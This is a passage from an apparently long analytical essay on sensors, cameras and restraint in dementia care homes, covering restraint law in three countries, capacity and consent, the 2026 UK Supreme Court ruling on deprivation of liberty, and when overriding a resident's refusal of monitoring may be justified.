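| Door that locks for one resident | Not under F604, but possibly involuntary seclusion | Yes | Yes, usually environmental restraint |
| Stove that cuts out | No | No | Possibly environmental restraint |
| Robot that stands in the way | Yes, if it keeps her in her chair | Yes | Yes, probably mechanical restraint |

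A silent alert can still restrict a resident who knows about it. If the 84-year-old woman stays in bed to avoid troubling the night worker, she is as restricted as someone who fears a siren. The American guidance, however, concentrates on audible alarms. In Australia, the word "rights" causes difficulty because the Act's list of rights includes personal privacy. Read literally, this could make almost any bedroom sensor a restrictive practice, though Parliament probably did not intend that. *Restrictive practices*, from the Australian aged care research body ARIIA, nevertheless describes surveillance technology for people with dementia as a form of physical restraint. This is hard to reconcile with the Rules, which define physical restraint by physical force.

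A location tag on a wristband that the resident can't undo meets two of the three American conditions. It doesn't meet the third, because reporting where she is doesn't restrict where she can go. However, the people who receive the information may restrict her. When William Anansi's daughter phoned him at the market and told him to come home, she was trying to persuade him. Taking him home against his will would have been restraint, even though the tag would have worked in the same way.

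An electronic lock can open for one resident and stay shut for another. The *Care Planning Tool* from Care England, an association of care providers, explains that a locked front door is a restraint for anyone without the code or a key. F604 does not fit doors well because a door is not next to the resident's body, so CMS covers locked areas under involuntary seclusion. In one of its examples, a home places a man in a secured unit at his representative's request. He asks for the door codes and then for a transfer, and staff refuse both until his doctor finds no clinical reason to keep him there. Afterwards he is afraid to leave his new room except for meals. CMS classifies this as actual harm.

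The three systems differ most clearly over the stove. Cutting its power leaves the resident free to walk about, so neither F604 nor section 6 applies. The Australian definition of environmental restraint, however, covers restricting access to items and activities, and QUT's *Restrictive Practices in Aged Care* (2025), a university factsheet, gives locking up sharp objects as an example. Whether a stove control counts as restraint may depend on its purpose. A switch that cuts the power when a pan overheats is meant to prevent a fire, and the resident can start cooking again, whereas a timer that stops her from cooking after six in the evening is aimed at her behaviour. Mrs Archer's automatic switch had let her go on cooking, so by the Australian wording, the restraint came when the housing manager took the cooker away.

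A robot parked against an armchair so that the resident can't stand up resembles one of the American examples of restraint, a chair placed so close to a wall that its occupant can't rise. A robot blocking a corridor fits less clearly, because it may not be next to her body. QUT counts security staff blocking a person from a room as physical restraint, but the Australian definition of mechanical restraint fits a machine better, since it covers any device that staff use to restrict movement for behavioural reasons. English law describes restraint as something one person does to another, so responsibility would presumably fall on whoever set the robot to block the way.

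### Where the definitions disagree

The least obvious difference between the American and English rules is how they treat accidental restraint. An American home is responsible for an alarm that frightens a resident, even if nobody foresaw that it would. In England, the extra conditions of section 6 apply to acts that a carer intends as restraint, so a home could argue that it only wanted to know when the resident got up. The American approach protects residents better here, because designers and managers rarely intend the fear their devices cause.

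The laws also differ on whom a restraint may protect and who can agree to it. Section 18 of the Aged Care Act allows a restrictive practice as a last resort to prevent harm to the resident or to others, whereas the English section covers only harm to the resident. In Australian care homes, a legally recognised substitute may consent for a resident who lacks capacity. This consent is necessary, but the other conditions still apply. In American homes, a medical symptom must also justify the restraint, and no relative can waive this requirement.

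### The least restrictive option

All three systems have some version of the rule that restraint should be the least restrictive option, meaning the one that limits the person least among the measures that would work. American homes must use the least restrictive alternative for the least time. Australian providers must try alternatives first as far as possible. Except in an emergency, a doctor, nurse practitioner or registered nurse who knows the resident from day to day must also assess whether a physical, mechanical or environmental restraint or seclusion is necessary. For England, 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint*, written by barristers, describes a strong presumption in favour of minimal restraint.

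A home has to decide what it is trying to achieve before it can compare measures. If it wants to stop the 84-year-old woman from falling on her way to the toilet, it might offer her help at half past one, install a light that comes on when she sits up, or use a silent alert. Each of these restricts her less than full-length rails. Only measures that work belong in the comparison, which may rule out the rails altogether.

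In one example from CMS, a man in a wheelchair fell several times after meals while trying to get to his bed. He had repeatedly asked for help to lie down after eating. Staff put a belt on him until they had finished in the dining room. He tried to stand with the belt on, the chair tipped over, and he went to hospital with a broken hand and bleeding around the brain. Staff had misjudged the purpose by looking for a way to keep him in the chair, when taking him to bed after lunch would have removed his reason for getting up.

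Measures are harder to compare when they limit different things. A silent camera leaves the woman free to walk but lets other people see her, while an audible alarm avoids that but may keep her in bed. A home that considers only movement will choose the camera, but the Australian reference to rights is a reason to consider privacy too. If the measures are otherwise similar, her preference should decide, because she is the one who has to sleep there. Using no device should also be an option. Australia's Statement of Rights includes a right to take personal risks, although she could not enforce it in court.

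### Do silent sensors replace bed rails?

The best argument for silent sensors is that a worker who can't otherwise tell when a resident gets up may want to keep her in bed, and rails are a simple way to do so. With a silent sensor, the resident can get up and someone can come to help her. Rails are also dangerous. CMS gives the example of a woman who crawled to the foot of her bed while the full rails were up, tried to walk, and broke her hip. It warns that falls from beds with raised rails are more likely to cause serious injury. Even Crowther and McGregor (2022), who are wary of much care technology, accept in *A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* that a silent sensor could help keep people safe without disproportionately limiting their liberty or privacy.

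Critics can reply that sensors also monitor people who were never restrained. If a home with 60 residents, six of whom have full bed rails, puts sensors in every bedroom, it begins to monitor 54 people who were already free to get up, even if all six sets of rails come down. Rails require an assessment and a written justification, which makes staff think before using them. The restraint rules require neither for a sensor that counts as observation, so the home has little reason to limit sensors to the six residents who stand to gain.

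The sensors can also make it easier to restrict people later. Crowther and McGregor warn of systems that lock the door when a person tries to leave alone or at an unscheduled time. If a home already has location tags and electronic locks, changing the settings may be enough to make the system lock the door instead of only sending an alert. Relatives can also extend the monitoring, as Lillian Campbell's son did when he added cameras.

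The argument for replacement is convincing for a resident whose rails are removed when her sensor is installed. For the other 54, the home needs a different reason to install sensors, such as reaching residents faster after a fall, and some of them may well want a sensor for that. Managers who claim that sensors have replaced restraints should be able to name the restraint that each sensor replaced. They should also count rails, belts and locked doors before installation and again six months later, since a home can easily end up with both sensors and rails.

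## Consent, assent and objection when capacity is impaired

Staff need an answer from the resident about even the least restrictive sensor. The 84-year-old woman who unplugs hers has moderate dementia, and nobody has established whether she can decide about it herself. Her daughter may offer to sign a consent form, and a care worker may take her good mood after supper as agreement. Neither the signature nor the mood is the woman's own consent, though each may help staff work out what she wants.

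### Capacity for one decision at one time

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A woman may lack the capacity to sell her house but still be able to decide whether a sensor stays in her room. She may also have capacity for a decision during the day but lack it at two in the morning, when she is half asleep. A note in her file that she "lacks capacity" is therefore of little use unless it specifies the decision and the date.

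In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has capacity. Anyone who believes a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not, and must first have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide. A choice that staff consider foolish does not by itself prove incapacity. The test has two parts: whether the person is unable to make the decision, and whether an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the reason. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), Northern Ireland's test is materially the same, though its wording also requires the person to "appreciate" the information relevant to the decision.

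For the bedside sensor, a worker could go through the test like this:

1. Name the decision. "May we keep this by your bed, so that it tells the night staff when you get up?" is a decision. "Can she manage her own safety?" is not.
2. Find out whether she understands the gist: what the sensor does, who gets the message, and what could happen with it or without it. Staff have to explain this in a way that suits her, for example by setting the sensor off and letting her see the handheld ring.
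3. Find out whether she can keep the information in mind long enough to choose. Forgetting it by lunchtime does not count against her.
4. Find out whether she can use or weigh it. If she would rather risk a fall than have somebody come in whenever she goes to the toilet, she is weighing. If she says she has never fallen, she may have forgotten the last time, and a reminder might be all she needs.
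5. Accept any way of communicating, including a nod or pointing.
6. Look for the cause of any failure. If she can't follow because her hearing aid is flat or her daughter keeps answering for her, she does not lack capacity under the Act.

Some devices are much easier to decide about than others. A pad that rings a night worker's handheld takes two minutes to explain. It takes much longer to explain a camera whose footage goes to a supplier who may use it to improve the software. A resident could therefore have capacity to decide about the pad but not about the camera. A home that chooses simple devices lets more of its residents decide for themselves.

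### Consent and what people mistake for it

| | Meaning | With the bedside sensor | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A person with capacity agrees freely, knowing what matters | She hears what the sensor does and says it can stay | The decision, until she changes her mind |
| Assent | A person who lacks capacity visibly accepts | She pats the sensor and says it looks after her | Nothing alone, but it supports a decision that others make in her interests |
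| Silence | She neither accepts nor resists | She lies still while a worker plugs it in | Nothing |
| Objection | She refuses or resists, in words or conduct, with or without capacity | She says "take it away", or pulls out the cable | The decision, if she has capacity; otherwise, others must weigh it |
| Proxy consent | Someone with legal authority decides for her | Her daughter signs under a power of attorney | The legal authority, but not whether the decision is a good one |

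The easiest mistake for staff to make is treating silence as assent. The residents who accepted QuietCare to appease a social worker would have looked willing to anyone who saw only the installation. Assent requires some positive sign, and it can lapse, as when a resident who welcomed the sensor in March is pulling at it in June.

Families often overestimate their power to give proxy consent. In England, a daughter cannot consent for her mother just because she is next of kin. She needs either a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which her mother must have made while she had capacity, or an appointment as deputy by the Court of Protection. Without either, staff decide in the mother's best interests. They should consult the daughter, but her signature does not count as consent. An attorney must also act in the mother's best interests and consider her present wishes, including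 any objection, even after giving consent.

### Why does she unplug the sensor?

When a woman with dementia unplugs a sensor, she may be objecting to it, showing a symptom of dementia or doing it by accident, and these can overlap. For example, dementia may make the sensor's blinking light seem threatening, and she may still dislike the light. Attributing the behaviour to dementia explains its cause, but staff still need to know whether she minds the sensor.

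They can start by keeping notes for two weeks on when she unplugs the device, what else she unplugs and what she says. If she also unplugs the television and the lamp, she may have been unplugging everything at bedtime for sixty years for fear of fire. A worker who is there when it happens can ask "What are you doing?", as the ATTILA fieldworker did.

Staff can then change one thing at a time, because each explanation predicts a different result. If she wants the socket, a second one should end the unplugging. If she doesn't know what the cable is, a label or a battery-powered sensor may help. If the light bothers her, a piece of tape over it will be enough. If she objects to people knowing that she is up, she will probably put a towel over the battery-powered sensor too, or send the worker away. She might also stop getting up, which staff could easily mistake for acceptance.

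It also matters who asks. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) describes the case of TW, a woman in an English care home. A very experienced assessor who had been unable to meet TW concluded that the home was not depriving her of her liberty. The judge found that TW had repeatedly voiced objections to living there, mainly to people from outside the home rather than to her daily carers. A night worker may therefore never hear a complaint about the sensor from a resident who objects to it.

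Staff should treat the unplugging as an objection until they know the reason. If she only wanted the socket, their mistake will lead to a few extra conversations and perhaps an extra visit at half past one. But if she was objecting and they treat it as an accident, they will probably hide the cable, and she will lose her one effective way of refusing.

### The Supreme Court's ruling on confinement

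In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* ([2026] UKSC 16), decided on 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court changed the law on when a person who lacks capacity can accept being confined. The case concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects physical liberty. Under Article 5, a person is deprived of liberty if they are confined to a restricted space for a material time, they have not validly consented, and the state is directly or indirectly responsible. The confinement must then follow a lawful procedure, and the person must be able to challenge it in court.

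Since 2014, British courts had followed *Cheshire West*, a ruling about three people with learning disabilities. A majority of the Supreme Court had adopted what it called an acid test, which was whether the person was under "continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave. It made no difference whether she was happy, how normal her home was or why staff supervised her. Lawyers generally also took the ruling to mean that someone who lacked the capacity to agree to her living arrangements could not validly consent to confinement.

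The test was simple and covered many people. Applications in England under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, the scheme for authorising confinement in care homes and hospitals, rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the next year. By 2022–23, councils were receiving about 300,000 a year and had a backlog of more than 120,000 cases, according to Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026). Councils were supposed to decide each application within 21 days. Safeguards do little for a resident if they are applied a year late, but under a narrower test many people would lose their claim to them.

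In 2025, Northern Ireland's Attorney General asked the UK Supreme Court whether the health minister could lawfully issue a new code of practice that would let a person without capacity consent through positive wishes and feelings. In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (Sales and Simler, 2026), all seven justices held that the minister could, and overruled *Cheshire West*.

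Decision-makers must now look at the person's whole situation instead of applying the acid test. They consider the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, what they are for, and how staff carry them out, including how closely the person is supervised, whether she can leave and whether she sees other people. They also consider how normal the setting is and how she feels about the restrictions. No single factor decides the matter. In borderline cases, they compare her situation with confinement in a prison cell. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, point out that the judges called it a fairly limited restriction to lock a care home's doors so that vulnerable residents don't wander into the street. All three are barristers who appeared in the case, two for the charities that opposed the change and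 one for the Attorney General.

The ruling also allows a person who lacks capacity to give valid consent to confinement. She must be conscious of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her living circumstances, be able to express a view about them and show that she accepts them. She need not be able to weigh the alternatives. If there is serious doubt about her attitude, nobody may infer consent.

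Solicitors Journal gives the example of another woman of 84, with advanced dementia, who lives behind a keypad door and leaves only with staff. She calls the home "my place", smiles when she comes back from family visits and has never tried to leave. Under *Cheshire West*, she was deprived of her liberty, but now she probably isn't. If she stood at the door every afternoon asking to go home, she could well be considered deprived of her liberty, even with the same door and keypad.

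### The court's reasons

Sales and Simler's main legal reason is that the European Court of Human Rights has always weighed a range of factors and has never used an acid test. In one Swiss case, it found no deprivation of liberty where a woman without legal capacity had agreed to stay in a nursing home after she arrived. British judges had also been looking for ways around *Cheshire West*, and Sales and Simler took this as a sign that the ruling was not giving them proper guidance.

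They also reasoned that a person's attitude changes how a restriction affects her. Someone who objects may argue, try to leave and end up struggling with staff, so the same locked door coerces her but may not coerce a contented neighbour. Some people are too ill to form any wish to leave. In the court's view, caring for them does not deprive them of liberty, because it does not prevent them from doing anything they could otherwise do.

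The moral argument is about dignity. Hall (2026), in the case note *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, quotes the judges' description of whether someone feels detained or at home as "a basic aspect of human experience". A person with dementia may misunderstand a great deal and still know whether she feels at home. The old test was meant to protect her rights, yet it required officials to treat her statement that she liked living there as legally irrelevant.

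### The charities' objections

Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society argued that the European cases did not fit British law. In many of those cases, a court had removed a person's legal capacity altogether, so it made sense to ask whether the person had in fact agreed to a particular placement. British law already tests capacity separately for each decision. The charities asked how a woman who had been found unable to decide about a particular care home could consent to being confined in it. The judges answered that valid consent under Article 5 concerns how she experiences her situation, while capacity concerns whether she can make an informed decision about it. This distinction is coherent, but it means that "consent" has two meanings in the same resident's file.

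The charities also doubted that anyone could identify a "positive attitude" reliably. People with disabilities may hide their distress, go along with suggestions or fear what will happen if they complain. Staff may attribute an objection to the person's condition. The judges accepted that this would be difficult but thought it crude to disregard everyone's views because some people's are hard to discover. They did not settle exactly how much evidence is needed. Under the draft code, the absence of an objection is not enough. Yet according to a passage Kelly and colleagues quote, a person who understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object can consent tacitly by not doing so. Whether a care home resident's silence counts as consent would then depend largely on what counts as a realistic opportunity.

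The objection about safeguards is the hardest to answer. If a woman is judged to be content, the locks and cameras remain, but she can lose her independent assessor and representative and her right to a speedy court review. The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports charities' fear that unnecessarily restrictive care will be harder to identify as a result. In a joint statement published in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, the charities also cite the loss of automatic legal aid and call the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, goes further, writing that the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land.

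The judges replied that the meaning of liberty should not be stretched to obtain inspections. Residents are still protected by their right to private life, the duty on others to act in their best interests, and care reviews, which councils should carry out at least once a year. This is persuasive as legal interpretation, but in practice those who run the home will often be the first to decide whether a resident is content, and they have reasons to hope that she is. The draft code makes them responsible for explaining at all times how she can be regarded as consenting. An explanation is a weaker check than a visit from an outsider, as the case of TW suggests, although the outside assessor in that case did not have all the relevant information.

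The change took effect at once. Kelly and colleagues explain that nobody can appeal the ruling itself to Strasbourg because it decided no individual's rights. Judges have started to work out its limits. In TW's case, the judge placed earlier decisions on a spectrum, from one about a young person happy in a foster placement to one about a man who objected to a secure placement far from his family. The decision about AR, who neither clearly objected nor clearly consented, fell in between. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) calls the AR decision the most comprehensive first attempt to apply the ruling as of early September.

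### What the ruling leaves open about sensors and data

The Supreme Court's ruling is about confinement. A woman who is happy to live in a care home has not thereby agreed to a microphone in her bedroom, and she may object to the microphone while remaining happy with the home. For care in England, the Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) states that the new definition of valid consent does not apply to consent to care and treatment, and that the requirements of the Mental Capacity Act are unchanged.

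Sensors can still matter to an Article 5 case because they add to supervision. *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) reproduces a passage that lists electronic monitoring, along with sedatives and physical restraints, among measures that care providers could overuse or abuse even in a person's own home. But the judges did not say how much monitoring turns supervision into confinement. A silent bed sensor probably adds little, but a location tag that brings a worker to the door whenever the resident approaches it adds much more because it makes leaving harder.

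The ruling did not address the risk that monitoring data may also be used as evidence of consent. A home could cite a year of door records in which a resident never tried to leave. She might be content, or she might have learned that somebody always turns her back. The record would look the same either way, so nobody should infer acceptance from it without talking to her.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the British version of it, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It requires a clear affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. A resident's quiet acceptance may help to show that she is not deprived of her liberty, but it can't serve as consent for a company to process recordings of her voice.

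Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. A home does not meet this condition if a worker can switch on a bedroom microphone with one tap but the resident has to write to head office to have it switched off. It is also doubtful how freely a resident can agree when she depends on the home for her meals and baths. Partly for this reason, a home may rely on another legal ground, such as its need to provide care. Giving her a consent form is then misleading, because the home intends to collect the data whatever she answers. A notice explaining what the home collects and how she can object would be more honest.

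### Whether an earlier wish binds a later self

Suppose the woman wrote at 76, when she had capacity, that she wanted every available sensor in her room because her mother had spent a night on the floor with a broken hip. At 84, she pulls out the cable. Philosophers have argued about conflicts like this since the 1990s, mostly over medical treatment.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin defended following the earlier wish. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. His main example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagined that she had signed a document years before, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He argued that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives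 by their own values. Someone with severe dementia can no longer judge her life as a whole, so on his view the decision she made while she was able to do so keeps its authority, even if she is now content.

Rebecca Dresser objected in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who write such instructions know little about what living with dementia will be like for them, and that once they do, they may no longer be able to revise what they wrote. Many people also don't plan their lives as a coherent story and care more about how things go from day to day. Dresser thought carers should give priority to a patient's current interests, above all when following the document would harm her. On this view, the fear or irritation the sensor causes the 84-year-old woman tonight counts for more than a sentence she wrote eight years ago.

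Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), agreed with Dworkin that values matter more than passing desires, but disagreed that people with dementia have lost their values. On her account, a person values something if she thinks it worth wanting and would regard losing interest in it as a mistake, even if she cannot survey her whole life. Many people with moderate dementia can still value things in this way, though they may need help to act on their values. If the woman pulls the cable out because she thinks it shameful for others to track her visits to the toilet, Jaworska would let that value govern. If she is only reacting to the blinking light, she may have a desire rather than a value, and covering the light with tape would satisfy it.

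Dworkin's argument is strongest for decisions that shape a whole life, such as refusing years of treatment. Agreeing to a bed sensor is seldom such a decision. The woman who agreed to one wanted to avoid lying on the floor all night, and a different device or more frequent rounds might achieve this without a fight over a cable. His argument would apply better to a fiercely private woman who wrote that no camera should ever film her and who now waves happily at the one in her room. Even Jaworska's view might support that earlier refusal if the woman no longer cares about privacy in any form.

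Advance consent has little legal force. Under Northern Ireland's draft code, a person with capacity cannot agree in advance to a future deprivation of liberty. In England and Wales, a valid advance decision under the Mental Capacity Act can bind doctors only when it refuses treatment. Whoever decides in the person's best interests must consider their other written wishes. This approach seems right for sensors. Earlier consent is a good reason to try a device and to explain it in the words the person used when they agreed, but it doesn't turn a present objection into agreement. Such documents also become outdated quickly, since someone who agreed to "sensors" in 2018 was probably not imagining software that infers their mood from their voice.

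### Asking while there is time

Clara Berridge's team built Let's Talk Tech, a web tool that a person with mild Alzheimer's disease and a relative who supports them work through together. It explains location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and artificial companions, including their possible benefits and drawbacks, and records what the person with dementia would want. Relatives can consult this record later, when the person may no longer be able to explain their preferences.

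*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (2022) reported a pilot in which 33 pairs enrolled and 29 finished. All but one were couples. More than 90 percent of participants found the length right and the information balanced, and all who finished the study completed the four technology modules. *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* (2023) compared answers before and after and found that participants understood the technologies better. Relatives also knew more about the other person's preferences and felt better prepared to decide, and both partners felt more in agreement about using technology.

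These results are encouraging, since families often avoid this conversation. But the pilot had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may come from taking part in a study and spending an hour on the subject. Couples who live together may also find it easier to talk than a mother and daughter who live an hour apart. A harder test would be whether relatives follow the recorded wishes when they have to choose a device years later.

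### What a good consent process contains

A single signature on admission covers too many separate choices. A resident may want the night worker to know that she is up but not her daughter, or accept a microphone that listens for calls for help but not one that assesses her mood. IEEE AgeTech recommends separate switches for each type of data, a short explanation whenever somebody adds a function, and an easily found way to pause monitoring. Its article is promotional and thinly sourced, but the recommendations are sensible. Residents should also be able to choose who receives their data and for what purpose, since data from a bed sensor installed to bring help could later be used in a sales presentation.

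A record for the woman of 84 might look like this, if she turns out to have capacity for these choices:

| Sensor | Recipient | Purpose | Her answer | When to ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed sensor | Night worker | Help on the way to the toilet | Yes, from 10 pm to 7 am | In three months |
| Bed sensor | Daughter | Reassurance | No | If she raises it |
| Microphone | Night worker | Calls for help | Yes, but no recordings | When the software changes |
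| Microphone | Supplier | Improving the product | No | Not again unless she raises it |
| Camera | Night worker | A look at the room after a fall | Not sure, so it stays off | Next week, in the morning |

The last column matters because a resident's health, her room and the software all change. Besides keeping to review dates, staff should ask again when:

- she objects, or stops showing that she accepts the device
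- the supplier adds a function or someone new will receive the information
- she comes back from hospital, or her capacity gets better or worse
- she changes rooms or gets a new room-mate
- the reason for the sensor has gone, for example after months without a fall.

Repeated requests for consent can also become a burden. A resident with poor memory who has to discuss the microphone every week may come to dread the conversation, and if she refuses, staff should not ask again every morning until she gives in. When a resident lacks capacity, a worker can often learn more by mentioning the sensor while making the bed and writing down how she reacts than by asking again. Staff should also tell her what has happened, for example, that the bed sensor alerted them.

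IEEE AgeTech also describes tools that give the user a brief cognitive check and send the decision to a proxy if the score is too low. This fits poorly with the Mental Capacity Act, because a score measures general ability on the day, whereas the Act requires a judgement about the specific decision after staff have tried to help the person make it. A woman who can't name the month may still know that she doesn't want a camera. Software could reasonably use a low score to simplify the explanation or suggest waiting until morning, but a person who knows her should judge whether she can decide.

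### Room-mates, visitors and camera laws

A sensor in a shared room also collects data about other people, and the resident can't consent for them. A microphone picks up the woman in the next bed, and a camera films her visiting daughter. A bed sensor is easier to confine to one person, which is a good reason to prefer it in a double room.

More than a dozen American states have laws on cameras in residents' rooms, starting with Texas in 2001. These laws mostly deal with cameras that residents or relatives install, often because they suspect neglect or abuse. Minnesota's law, in force since 2020, is unusually careful about objection. If a medical professional finds that a resident can't understand electronic monitoring, her representative may consent for her unless she has affirmatively objected. The representative must first explain the device to her, including who may see the recordings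 and that she can decline, and ask whether she wants it. She can refuse orally, visually or with communication aids, so a shake of the head could be enough to stop the camera, whether or not she has capacity.

Room-mates must also consent in writing. Residents and room-mates can set conditions, such as no sound or no filming while someone dresses, and can have the device switched off at any time. If a room-mate refuses, the home must make a reasonable attempt to accommodate the resident who wants the camera, for example by offering another room. Visitors get less protection. A sign at the entrance warns them that devices may be recording, and a visitor who objects can only leave or ask the resident to turn the camera off.

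Minnesota's rules cover devices that capture sound or video, so they don't apply to radar units or pressure pads. A daughter needs her mother's answer before she puts a camera on the shelf, but this law doesn't require one for a radar unit that tracks her mother's movements all night. Legislators understandably began with cameras, which relatives were already hiding in clocks and teddy bears. The Minnesota procedure, which requires a conversation, a form and a willingness to accept a refusal, would work just as well for radar units.

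### Ireland's planned impact assessment

Ireland is instead placing a duty on the care provider. From 2027, residential care homes will have to declare where they use CCTV, including in which bedrooms and bathrooms, and why. Highland Radio, relaying a report in the Irish Examiner, says that providers will also be expected to carry out a "digital monitoring technology impact assessment" that considers the reason for using the technology, its effects, and human rights, privacy and safety. The rules also cover wearables and connected medical devices that measure things like heart rate and blood pressure.

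Requiring care homes to justify monitoring in writing addresses a weakness of consent, which leaves each resident to judge a system the home has already bought. A manager who has to explain why a bathroom needs a camera may conclude that it doesn't, so no resident has to refuse one. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people at high risk, but many homes will find a duty written specifically for bedroom monitoring and wearables easier to apply.

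The assessment can't replace the resident's own answer, however. A home might show that bed sensors are proportionate for its residents in general and still have one woman who pulls hers out every night. It would be useful to include such objections in the assessment. If eight of 60 residents unplug or cover the same device, that suggests a problem with the device, which the home could easily miss if each objection were recorded only in the resident's own file.

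## When overriding a resident's refusal can be justified

Staff can accept that the 84-year-old woman means "no" when she unplugs her sensor and still think they should plug it back in. The argument for overriding her has five premises:

1. Without the measure, she or somebody else is likely to suffer serious harm.
2. The measure would make that harm less likely or less severe.
3. She lacks capacity for this decision, or her refusal endangers other people.
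4. Nothing less restrictive would work.
5. The harm averted outweighs the burden of the measure and of being overruled.

If all five claims are true, staff may go ahead despite the resident's refusal. Anyone who wants to stop them needs to refute only one claim. People who disagree about the value of safety and freedom should still be able to agree on whether harm is likely and whether the device would reduce it, because these are questions of fact. The argument concerns what is morally justified, and the law may demand more.

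### Is serious harm likely?

Sawadogo and colleagues cite research in which about 4 percent of falls in nursing homes caused a fracture. About 12 percent caused a head injury, a severe cut or other serious injury, though that estimate is very uncertain (1 to 36 percent). At 1.7 falls per resident per year, a home can expect about one fracture a year for every 15 residents. The woman has fallen before, so her risk is probably higher.

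Whether this makes harm "likely" depends on the period considered. For an average resident, the chance of a fracture on any one day is about one in 5,400, which hardly justifies a struggle over a cable tonight. The risk over a year is large enough to take seriously, but a manager who relies on the yearly figure must weigh it against a year of overruling the resident.

The people who judge the risk may also overestimate it. Research cited by Sawadogo and colleagues found that nurses often feel guilty when an older person falls and doubt whether they are giving good care. A worker who expects to blame herself for a fall has a reason to insist on the sensor even when the danger to the resident is small. Staff should therefore start from the resident's record of falls and injuries and ask what has changed since the last fall.

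### Would the measure reduce it?

In TELEHPAD, the French trial of night-time cameras, 33.0 percent of residents without cameras and 20.2 percent of those with them had a serious fall within a year. The number needed to monitor is the number of residents who must live with a camera for a year to spare one of them a serious fall:

number needed to monitor = 1 / (risk without cameras − risk with cameras) = 1 / (0.330 − 0.202) = 1 / 0.128 ≈ 8

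Of those eight residents, about five would have had no serious fall anyway, and one or two would have a serious fall despite the camera. The estimate is much less certain than it appears when given as a single number.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk | Number needed to monitor for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned, as published | 12.8 percentage points | 8 (95 percent range about 4 to 90) |
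| Only residents followed for the year | 10.8 percentage points | 9 (the data also fit no effect or some harm) |
| The cameras have no effect | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the argument for overriding fails whatever a person's values. Even a daughter who would accept any intrusion to save her mother from a broken hip has no reason to insist on a device that does not prevent broken hips.

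TELEHPAD's definition of a serious fall also includes much more than broken bones. If a system prevents 19 percent of falls, the reduction among the residents followed, and fractures drop in proportion, a home would have to monitor about 77 residents for a year to prevent one fracture. Anyone who cites broken hips to justify an override should use that number rather than eight.

The case for alerts is better if the harm is a long time on the floor. Sawadogo and colleagues cite research in which 10 percent of people who fell stayed on the ground for more than an hour. At 1.7 falls per resident a year, that is about one such fall a year for every six residents, and an alert that brings a worker within minutes should prevent many of them from lasting that long. TELEHPAD did not measure this benefit. Staff must also show that the sensor reduces the same harm they say the woman is at risk of.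 They can't cite fractures as the risk and then faster help as the benefit.

TELEHPAD is also poor evidence about monitoring people who resist, because everyone in the trial had agreed to take part or had a proxy agree for them. If she gets out of bed to pull out a cable, she may fall.

### Capacity, danger to others and two kinds of paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines a paternalistic act as one that interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, only because the person interfering thinks it will do her good. Plugging a resident's sensor back in against her wishes, for her own sake, fits this definition, but cutting off a resident's gas solely to protect his neighbours does not.

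Soft paternalism allows interference only when someone may not be acting voluntarily or may not know the facts. The standard example, from John Stuart Mill, is a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks another language, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him go. Hard paternalism sometimes permits stopping him even then.

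The case for putting safety first is strongest when a resident refuses because she has forgotten the danger. If the woman says she doesn't need a sensor because she has never fallen, she is like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe. Her refusal rests on a factual mistake, and she might choose differently if she remembered. But soft paternalism first gives staff a reason to remind her and ask again. They have grounds to go further only if she can't remember what they told her long enough to use it in her decision.

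Incapacity also doesn't show that the woman is wrong to refuse. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standards from those that are mistaken only by someone else's. If she has always dreaded lying helpless on the floor, unplugging the sensor may be a mistake by her own standards. But staff who call her refusal a mistake are probably applying their own standards if she has always hated people knowing her business. Her family can help staff work out which is the case, if staff ask what she cared about and not just what the family would prefer.

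Hard paternalists would sometimes override even people who have capacity. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope quotes the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who argue that the duty to do good can sometimes justify restricting autonomous actions. This view is appealing when a small intrusion would prevent a death. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) sets out one reply, that a policy of permitting paternalism tends to do more harm than good in the long run. If care home managers could overrule competent residents whenever they expected a net benefit, they would do so in the many cases where they misjudge the risk or the device. Even someone who cares only about residents' welfare may therefore want a firm rule against overruling competent residents.

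Danger to others, such as a fire, can justify overriding the refusal of a resident who has capacity, because the neighbours have not agreed to the risk. When people misuse this reason, they usually stretch it to cover a relative's worry or a worker's extra trip down the corridor. Those burdens are real, but they are not comparable to the danger of a fire.

### Would anything less restrictive work?

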